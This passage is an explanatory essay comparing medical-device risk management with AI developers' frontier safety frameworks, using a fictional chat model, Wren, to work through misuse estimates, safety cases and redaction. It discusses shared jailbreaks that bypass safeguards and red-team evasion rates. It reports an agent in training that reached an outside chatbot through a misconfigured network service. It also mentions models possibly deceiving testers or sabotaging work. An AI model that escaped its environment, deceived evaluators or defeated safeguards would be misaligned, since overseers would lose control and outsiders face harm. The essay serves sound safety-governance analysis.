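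Suppose Wren has five such hazards, each with an estimate of 0.008 harms a year. Each is within its limit of 0.01, but the total is 0.04, twice an overall limit of 0.02. Expected numbers can be added even if the hazards are connected, although the total means little unless the harms are similar in severity. A connection would raise the estimates themselves. If 10% of attackers had a bypass that worked for all five tasks, the company could expect about one harm a year.

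An overall limit also discourages companies from splitting one hazard into several. Without it, a company that listed one hazard as two would be allowed 0.01 harms a year for each.

The unit used for the limit also matters. If Wren became more popular and the number of attempts doubled, the estimate of 0.008 would rise to 0.016 and fail, although the safeguards were no worse. A limit per conversation would avoid this, but it would let the total risk grow with use. Aviation uses a limit of this kind. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calculate that one catastrophic event per billion flight hours is equivalent to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. With 10,000 planes always in the air, there would be one about every 11 years. But passengers bear most of the risk of flying and at least get more journeys from it, while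 more conversations with Wren don't benefit a person whom an attacker might infect.

Disclosure would also have to work differently, since a warning would not protect the people an attacker might injure. Wren's company could still publish its limits, its range of estimates and the assumptions behind them without describing any attack.

### The rules AI developers use

Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Each developer set one implicitly when it chose its safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. Developers' more recent documents are clearer about who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence they consider.

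OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development. Staff prepare a report that lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, describes how well they work and assesses the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

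OpenAI sets a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't specify what level of residual risk would be acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). This framework is closer to ISO 14971. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, allows a safety margin, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. The framework also covers smaller catastrophes, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, OpenAI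 defines its risk tiers mainly by what a model can do, such as helping a novice to create a known biological threat, and still gives no number for acceptable risk.

OpenAI had to apply its rules to a difficult case within three months. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first from the company to do so.

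OpenAI's caution helped here, because the company acted before it was sure. But the 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI therefore had no finished criterion for its most dangerous category when a model approached that category. On 18 August, according to Constantin, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Device makers may revise their criteria too, and a revision can make them stricter. Still, a company that rewrites its criteria while judging a product against them loses much of the protection of fixing them in advance.

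Anthropic made a larger change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

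For the threshold covering known chemical and biological weapons, the recommendation is that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk remaining from each threat after mitigation, then the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The order is very similar to that in ISO 14971, but without a level of risk fixed in advance. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words such as "low" and "very unlikely" to rate risks in its main claims about misaligned AI. Two readers could agree with every rating and have quite different probabilities in mind.

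thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the February rewrite broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) does publish a log of the changes, so outsiders can at least see when a criterion moves. The entry for May 2026, for example, records a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

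Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The safety case has to show that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft rates a model's risk again after mitigation. A model rated low or medium can go ahead, while one rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation. Microsoft also weighs the model's benefits against the remaining risk.

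xAI has set a number. In August 2025 it adopted a target of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This has the great merit that a tester can show whether xAI has met it. But it is a criterion for a safeguard, and xAI would still need to estimate how many people would misuse the answers and what they could do with them. Nor is 5% very low for someone who can try again. If each try were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 14 tries. The figure also depends on which queries the testers choose.

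### Risk compared with a baseline

Some developers also consider marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what would exist without it. Suppose nine out of ten people who get the dangerous answer from Wren would otherwise have got it from a competitor's model. If Wren's safeguards fail independently, four people a year get the answer from it, but on average only 0.4 of them would not have got it otherwise. Wren's marginal risk is then 0.0008 harms a year, a tenth of its absolute risk. With the shared bypass, the marginal risk is about 0.02 harms a year, still twice the limit.

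This comparison may be correct for one company but misleading for the industry as a whole. The competitor can make the same calculation, because its own users could have turned to Wren. Each company can then call its contribution negligible, even though together they supply almost everyone who succeeds.

Anthropic gives a serious argument for considering competitors anyway. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The public might be no safer, or even less safe. But the argument depends on predicting what competitors will do, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to predict that they will go ahead without strong safeguards.

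Both companies have tried to limit how they use this reasoning. OpenAI may relax its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve it. Anthropic must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

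Whether a risk seems acceptable depends heavily on the baseline. To decide whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a dangerous model. If a company instead compares its model with competitors' current ones, each careless release by a competitor allows it to take more risk.

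Device makers use relative standards too. A pump cleared through the 510(k) route must be substantially equivalent to its predicate. But the FDA can act against a predicate that turns out to be unsafe, whereas Wren's competitor may never have had to satisfy any reviewer.

### Linking safeguards to a stated tolerance

Campos and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation SaferAI, propose a more explicit rule. The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If it can't quantify severity, it can describe a scenario and set a maximum probability for it. Their example is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

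The developer then turns this tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. The control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the corresponding control threshold. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold) determine the third.

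For Wren, the risk indicator could be a test of how much the model helps novices with the dangerous task when it has no safeguards. Suppose experts use the result to estimate P2, the probability that a person who has the answer goes on to cause harm. With 1,000 attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.01 harms, the control thresholds would be:

| Help that Wren gives novices | Experts' estimate of P2 | Highest share of attempts that may succeed |
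|---|---|---|
| Slight | 1 in 5,000 | 5% |
| Moderate | 1 in 500 | 0.5% |
| Great | 1 in 50 | 0.05% |

If the safeguards fail independently, 0.4% of attempts succeed, and the company can release a model that gives moderate help but not one that gives great help. If the safeguards' failures overlap completely, 2% of attempts succeed, and the company can release only a model that gives slight help. With the shared bypass, more than 10% succeed, and the company can't release any of the three.

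The company could draw up this table before training the model, so that it would know how strong its safeguards would have to be if the model scored higher. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before training to avoid delays later. They also observe that developers have few effective safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can often vary only the model's capabilities. If it can't meet a control threshold, it must pause development.

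The table is no more accurate than the estimates of P2. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts how well a model would have to perform to raise the chance of a particular crime by a given amount. One of their examples is a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. The question is sensible, but the experts might be badly wrong, and then a precise threshold such as 0.05% would be wrong too. Even so, the table is easier to criticise than the phrase "sufficiently minimize", because a reviewer who disagrees with an estimate can work out how it affects the decision.

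### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act resembles device law most closely. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must control risks well enough to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. The device regulation uses almost the same wording. The companies must choose controls in much the same order of preference as device makers, starting with design as far as technically feasible. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand.

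However, a general-purpose chat model such as Wren is not automatically a high-risk system. The category mostly covers particular uses, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it also proposed amending the Act's list of product laws as part of its simplification of the medical device rules.

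Wren would face different rules if it counted as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Act gives the Commission power to enforce this from 2 August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The tiers can be defined by capabilities alone, so a company could meet this part of the Code without publishing a probability of harm.

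California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and how they review the adequacy of their mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework, but the Act does not set a maximum level of risk.

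ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, but makers of riskier devices must then satisfy the FDA or a notified body before selling them. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models requires a developer to get that kind of approval.

### Can a company accept a risk for other people?

Borrowing this part of the device makers' method is open to a serious moral objection. A patient who uses a pump bears its risk and also gets its benefit, but the people Wren's attacker might injure are outsiders who may get nothing from Wren. They have not agreed to the risk, and the company profits by taking it, so the company has no right to accept it on their behalf.

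The claim about patients is mostly true, because the person at risk is usually the person the pump is meant to help, and a doctor who knows that person can choose another treatment. But an unconscious patient can't agree to the risk, and the manufacturer has accepted it before any patient sees the pump. Devices can also harm people other than patients. An X-ray machine can expose staff, for example, which is one reason the EU device regulation also protects users and other people.

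People who never use Wren may still benefit from it, for example if it helps researchers develop a vaccine. The risk to each of these outsiders may also be tiny, far smaller than risks most of us accept for a minor convenience. Suppose each harm is an outbreak that kills 1,000 people. At 0.008 harms a year, the expected number of deaths is eight a year, which gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-billion annual risk of death.

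That calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because dividing expected deaths by the world's population makes almost any product look safe. The total is still eight expected deaths a year, or about 200 with the shared bypass. The company would also have to show that stricter safeguards would have prevented the vaccine research. Otherwise, outsiders could have had the vaccine without the extra risk.

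The claim about consent is true, but it does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Nobody could obtain the consent of everyone who might catch an infection. People who live under a flight path have not individually agreed to the risk of a crash either, and few conclude that flying is wrong. A public authority sets the limit on that risk for them. It is accountable to many of the people exposed and makes no profit from the flights.

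This suggests answering the objection by having someone other than the company set the limit. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, developers should state their own risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, according to Campos and colleagues. Wren's company could take these steps now, but it would still be choosing how much risk other people should bear.

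Outside approval would go further. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are adequate. The external review in its policy is much weaker. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their criticisms. But Anthropic requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report, and the reviewers can't block a release.

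Companies can also hold models back voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The difference is large for outsiders, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes and its competitors need not join in.

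A public limit would work only if outsiders also scrutinized the estimates. Wren's estimates ranged from 0.0008 to about two harms a year, depending on the assumptions about its safeguards and P2. If the law set a limit of 0.01 harms a year but let the company choose the assumptions, the company could nearly always pass. The regulator would need the power to reject an estimate, or to insist on the shared-bypass figure until the company had good evidence against it.

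The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to give the company the final decision, but not a reason to reject the procedure. A regulator would still need criteria fixed in advance, an estimate for each hazard, an overall limit and a reason for accepting the remaining risk. It would also be accepting risk on behalf of people in other countries, because an outbreak could easily cross a border. Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their rules and standards of evidence, mainly to prevent a race to the bottom. That would help, but people in a country with no say in those rules would be in much the same position as Wren's outsiders are now.

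## Recording the argument: risk management files and safety cases

A regulator can reject a company's risk estimate only if it can find out how the company arrived at it. Device makers record this reasoning in the risk management file, and some also write a safety case, which uses the evidence to argue that the device is acceptably safe. Both documents could help an outsider check a decision to release Wren, the fictional chat model.

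### What the file contains

The risk management file contains the plan with its acceptance criteria, the analysis and evaluation of each risk, the evidence for each control, the judgment on overall residual risk, the review before release, and whatever the manufacturer learns after sale. These records can be stored in different places, so a pump maker can leave test reports in its engineering archive as long as the file refers to them.

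ISO 14971 requires traceability, which means that a reviewer can follow the records from any hazard to the decision to accept the remaining risk. Starting from free flow in an infusion pump, the reviewer should find the clamp that controls it, the inspection showing that every pump has a clamp, the bench test showing that the clamp works, and the signed decision. Links that also work backwards are useful because, if a supplier changes the spring in the clamp, an engineer can start from the clamp and find every risk that depends on it.

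Following the links by hand is slow. According to Gorczyca and colleagues, auditors can never examine every relevant point of a submission in detail and spend a considerable part of their time finding their way around the documents. The researchers developed Riskman, a machine-readable format, so that a computer could do some of this work. The manufacturer writes the file as a web page that people can read normally, with hidden labels marking the phrases that describe the hazard, the harm, and so on.

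The main record in Riskman is a "controlled risk", which links one analysed risk to the arguments that the manufacturer has reduced it and to the level of risk that remains. Each argument is a claim that can branch into narrower claims, and every branch must end in a record of what the manufacturer did, with a pointer to the evidence. For the insulin pump with the faulty vibration alarm, the top claim is that the patient has other ways of noticing a problem. This branches into claims about the visual signal and the audible alarm, and the claim about the audible alarm leads to a narrower claim that the sound complies with IEC 60601, a standard for electrical medical equipment.

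A program then checks the labelled file against a set of rules. It can flag:

- a risk with no control
- a branch that ends without a record of what the manufacturer did
- a residual probability or severity higher than the initial one
- an overall probability that does not match P1 and P2.

Companies can add their own rules, such as one that rejects any residual risk in a forbidden cell of their risk matrix. Gorczyca and colleagues predict, based on a prototype and conversations with the industry, that manufacturers will avoid a first round of corrections from the notified body, which could bring a device to market several months sooner.

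The program can't check whether half a millimetre of insulation is enough to prevent a shock, and no program can prove that the manufacturer has listed every hazard. The same limits would apply to Wren. A rule could confirm that 20% of 2% is 0.4%, but the company might still have been wrong to multiply the two miss rates.

### One entry for Wren

Wren's company could not sign an entry for the model as it stands. It cannot rule out a shared bypass, and the estimate with a shared bypass, 0.21 harms a year, is far above its limit of 0.01. Suppose it therefore returns to the top of the device makers' order of preference and retrains Wren on data from which it has removed material about the dangerous task. The entry might then look like this, with every detail invented:

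| Field | Entry BIO-1: help with the dangerous biological task |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wren's ability to give useful help with the task |
| Sequence of events | A person who intends harm opens an account, disguises the request and gets an answer past the safeguards |
| Hazardous situation | That person has the answer |
| Harm | Illness and death among other people; top level of the company's severity scale |
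| Estimate before controls | 1,000 attempts a year, all successful, of which 1 in 500 leads to harm: 2 harms a year |
| Controls | (a) Filtered training data; (b) refusal training; (c) classifier; (d) account monitoring |
| Verification that the controls are in place | (a) A search of the training data found none of the listed material. (b) The running model is the approved one. (c) A marked test request reached the classifier through the website, the app, partners' software and contractors' accounts. (d) The monitoring system flagged a planted account |
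| Verification of effectiveness | (a) With the other safeguards off, novices using Wren did barely better on a harmless substitute task than novices without it. (b) Adaptive testers got past refusal training in 20% of attempts. (c) The classifier blocked 750 requests out of 750, but the estimate uses its older miss rate of 2% because attackers adapt. (d) The estimate gives monitoring no credit |
| Residual risk | About 104 successful attempts a year, assuming that 10% of attackers share a bypass, of which 1 in 20,000 leads to harm: 0.005 harms a year |
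| New risks from the controls | Wrongful refusal of urgent medical questions: see entry MED-4 |
| Reason for acceptance | Below the limit of 0.01, which the company set before testing, even with a shared bypass |
| Owner | Head of safeguards; the chief risk officer signed the acceptance on 3 November |
| Versions | Wren 4.1, training data filter 2, classifier 7, monitoring rules 12 |
| Expiry | 3 May, or earlier if any listed version changes, Wren gains web search, or testing suggests that more than 15% of attempts succeed |

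A reviewer can see from this entry that the decision depends much more on the figure of 1 in 20,000 than on how well the safeguards perform. At 1 in 20,000, the limit allows 200 successful attempts a year, so the safeguards could perform somewhat worse without changing the decision. If the figure were 1 in 5,000, the residual risk would be about 0.02 harms a year and the entry would fail. The reviewer should therefore ask who supplied the 1 in 20,000 figure and how they derived it from the trial with novices. A good file would link to each specialist's estimate at that point, including the ones the company didn't use.

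The expiry field has no direct equivalent for most pumps. Web search is listed because it could undermine the filter, and the version numbers are included because results from testing classifier 7 do not establish how classifier 8 performs.

### From a file to a safety case

Each entry in a risk management file covers one hazard, so a file with 300 entries can be complete and still leave the reader to work out why the product as a whole is safe enough. A safety case starts with the conclusion that the product is safe enough and divides it into narrower claims until evidence supports each one.

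According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers have since used them for aircraft, cars and tall buildings. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which separates goals, the reasoning that connects them, and the supporting evidence. The reasoning is the easiest part to leave out of a risk management file. Wren's file contains tests of refusal training and the classifier, but a safety case would also need to give a reason to believe that the two results can be combined.

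Feakins and colleagues treat risk management as the foundation of a safety case, since the case's claims refer to hazards that someone has already identified, reduced and logged. A safety case therefore does not replace the risk management file, and its claims would be unsupported without the file's records.

The FDA asked for both from makers of infusion pumps. From 2005 through 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In April 2010 it launched an initiative to improve the pumps, with draft guidance that asked manufacturers to submit an assurance case, the broader term for this kind of argument. The final guidance of December 2014 kept the request. An assurance case has to explain which hazard each test report addresses, which an ordinary submission can fail to do even if it includes hundreds of reports.

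Much less is known about the results. Gorczyca and colleagues credit assurance cases with advancing safety management in the device industry, but they also quote a judgment that healthcare remains less mature in this respect than other safety-critical industries. They give no injury figures, which would be hard to interpret because the same guidance also asked for other improvements, such as more testing with users. Riskman uses a deliberately simplified form of assurance case, which suggests that manufacturers found the full version hard work.

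### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version of the hypothetical example that AISI summarised. The developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm and wants to show that safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

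A red team first measures how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The uplift model then converts that time into risk. Its central equation is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many a novice makes per day when nothing is blocked, and *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The two functions *p* give the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). Suppose a novice needs 30 answers and uses three a day, which takes 10 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 50 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 10 days without safeguards, and many people will have given up by day 60.

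The developer calculates the expected damage by averaging the chance of success over the time people are willing to spend, then multiplying by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success. It then subtracts the damage expected if nobody had released the model. The difference must be below T.

The safety case divides this top claim, C0, into narrower ones. Claims C2, C2.2 and C2.2.1 only group the claims beneath them, so the table leaves them out.

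| Claim | Support | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route | Experts interpret tests of dangerous capabilities | Judgment, informed by tests |
| C2.1: The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own policies | A promise |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what real misusers would ask | Expert assessment | Judgment |
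| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are no stronger in practice than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two set-ups, and experts' view that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day | Both |
| C2.2.1.4: The red team is more competent than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives | Credentials, pay and access to information | Mostly evidence |
| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that sabotage of the training data and deception by the model are implausible here | Mostly judgment |
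| C2.2.2: The estimate of how much time account bans cost an attacker is cautious | A separate red-team exercise, which experts adjust for illegal methods | Both |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not underestimate current risk | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Judgment |
| C2.2.4: The model gives an upper limit for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations whose assumptions experts assess | Judgment |
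| C2.3: The forecast risk is below T | Calculation | Follows if the other claims hold |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a view that no outsider is likely to want and be able to remove them | A promise and judgment |

Most of the evidence concerns how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The steps linking that difficulty to injuries rely on expert judgment, much as Wren's entry does. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them.

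C2.2.1.3 depends on the experts' judgment that a fourth answer in a day is useless. In the test, the developer repairs weaknesses after every three answers the red team obtains or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. In the real product, it repairs them only every 24 hours. The red team therefore faces stronger safeguards than a fast attacker would, and the test is cautious only if the experts are right. A reader who saw only the red team's results would not learn of this condition.

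The month allowed by C2.1 is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues check it by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With the example's numbers, risk takes three months to reach the threshold, so one month is quick enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if people are sharing it online. Clymer and colleagues also concede that their case is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to cause harm, or where harm could follow within days.

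C2.2.1.5 has a different weakness. It rests partly on a 2025 judgment that language models did not seem able to deceive their testers reliably, and a developer would have to defend that judgment again for each new model.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases start from a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before delivery are only part of the argument. For Wren, filtering the training data does more to reduce the residual risk than anything the red team could measure later. A safety case that began after training might mention the filter only as background.

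### What AI developers record

OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

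On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model moves to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The internal Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

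A safety case for stopping a research model should cover the whole time from the breach to the stop. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but this is only the last part of that time. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for about another two and a half hours. Most of that delay came before anyone gave an order to stop. OpenAI says the system now stops work automatically when it detects internet access.

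Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a risk management file. The August edition is 186 pages long and covers four kinds of threat. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity specialist, the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons upward after finding a gap in its classifiers.

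The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, over eleven months, the company had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without its filters against biological weapons. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk may have been modest. But the company had rated its safety in February without knowing about the gap. Testing how well the filters recognise an attack could not have revealed the gap, because the filters were not running on those conversations. A regular check that they were in place on every route, like the one in Wren's entry, probably would have revealed it.

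METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still have been true. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

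In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's report and found that it understated the acceleration. A safety case would depend on the size of this speedup, and outsiders learned of the disagreement only because METR had access to internal evidence.

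### Confirmation bias

Anyone who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Leveson made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was full of errors. Those involved widely assumed that an aircraft that had been in service for 30 years was safe anyway, so they treated the exercise as paperwork. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" to encourage a more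 sceptical attitude. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar criticism of safety cases for AI, arguing that they harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves doing this from the start of development. In their view, the danger is "paper safety", where a company writes the document at the end to approve what it has already built. This is a fair description of good practice, but a team that has logged its hazards from the first day still has an incentive to release its model.

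Independent challenge is a stronger reply. Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with a review by colleagues who had not written it and another by METR. OpenAI has gone further by inviting assessors to work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on disputes and conflicts of interest.

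The Nimrod project had an independent adviser too, and the review criticised the adviser for endorsing work it had not properly checked. An independent reviewer therefore also needs the underlying records, enough time to read them and a reason to look for mistakes. Wren's company could ask a second team to write the best possible argument that entry BIO-1 is wrong, which would probably start with the 1 in 20,000 figure. The company could pay the team for every error it finds, just as companies already pay people who report jailbreaks.

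### What a company can publish

A pump maker can describe a faulty alarm without helping anyone hurt a patient, but Wren's company can't publish its whole entry, because a list of the disguises that got past refusal training would show attackers how to get past it too. Even a table of miss rates by language could help them choose where to start.

Much of the entry would be of little use to an attacker, though. Besides its limit and its estimates, the company could publish the kinds of control, the owner and the expiry date. It would withhold the task, the test requests and the working attacks. It could publish details of an attack after fixing the weakness, but should first check whether the attack works on other companies' models.

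Outsiders then need some assurance that the missing parts do not change the conclusion. METR saw drafts of Anthropic's pilot report with and without the redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It could therefore compare the public version with the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later model, explicitly covers the redactions made for the public version.

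METR has also used a short declaration that other reviewers could copy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a "redaction summary statement" in which METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Such a declaration is not always possible. For METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since a faster race could be dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Protecting the public from attackers and protecting a lead over rivals can both justify a redaction, and readers cannot tell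 which reason applies. The company should therefore label each redaction with its reason and let the reviewer state publicly whether that reason is sound.

thezvi (2026) had doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worthwhile, but welcomes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the August edition revealed alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. The praise is conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which only someone with access to the full file could confirm.

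## Keeping the assurance valid when the model changes

Entry BIO-1, the record that lets the fictional company release Wren, expires whenever the company changes the model, the training data filter, the classifier or the monitoring rules. If the company updates its classifier every week, it must redo the entry each time. Makers of medical AI have had a milder version of this problem, and the FDA now lets them get some changes authorised before they make them.

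### Significant changes and locked devices

An American manufacturer can make small changes to a device without the FDA's permission, as long as it records them. It needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For devices approved through the PMA process, nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original approval. Changing the colour of an infusion pump's case would rarely affect safety or effectiveness, but changing its clamp probably would.

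Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices the FDA had approved through PMA by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Software that learned from every patient would need new permission almost continuously. It would also soon differ from the version the FDA had reviewed, and under the rules the device in use was supposed to match the approved one. Manufacturers therefore "locked" their AI devices, meaning the model stopped learning once it was approved.

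Locking the software keeps the test results relevant, but the manufacturer can't use data collected after approval to improve it, and it may perform worse on patients or in conditions unlike those in its training data. Most AI devices on the market are still locked, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after sale. The paper counts more than 1,500 AI devices authorised in the United States by June 2026.

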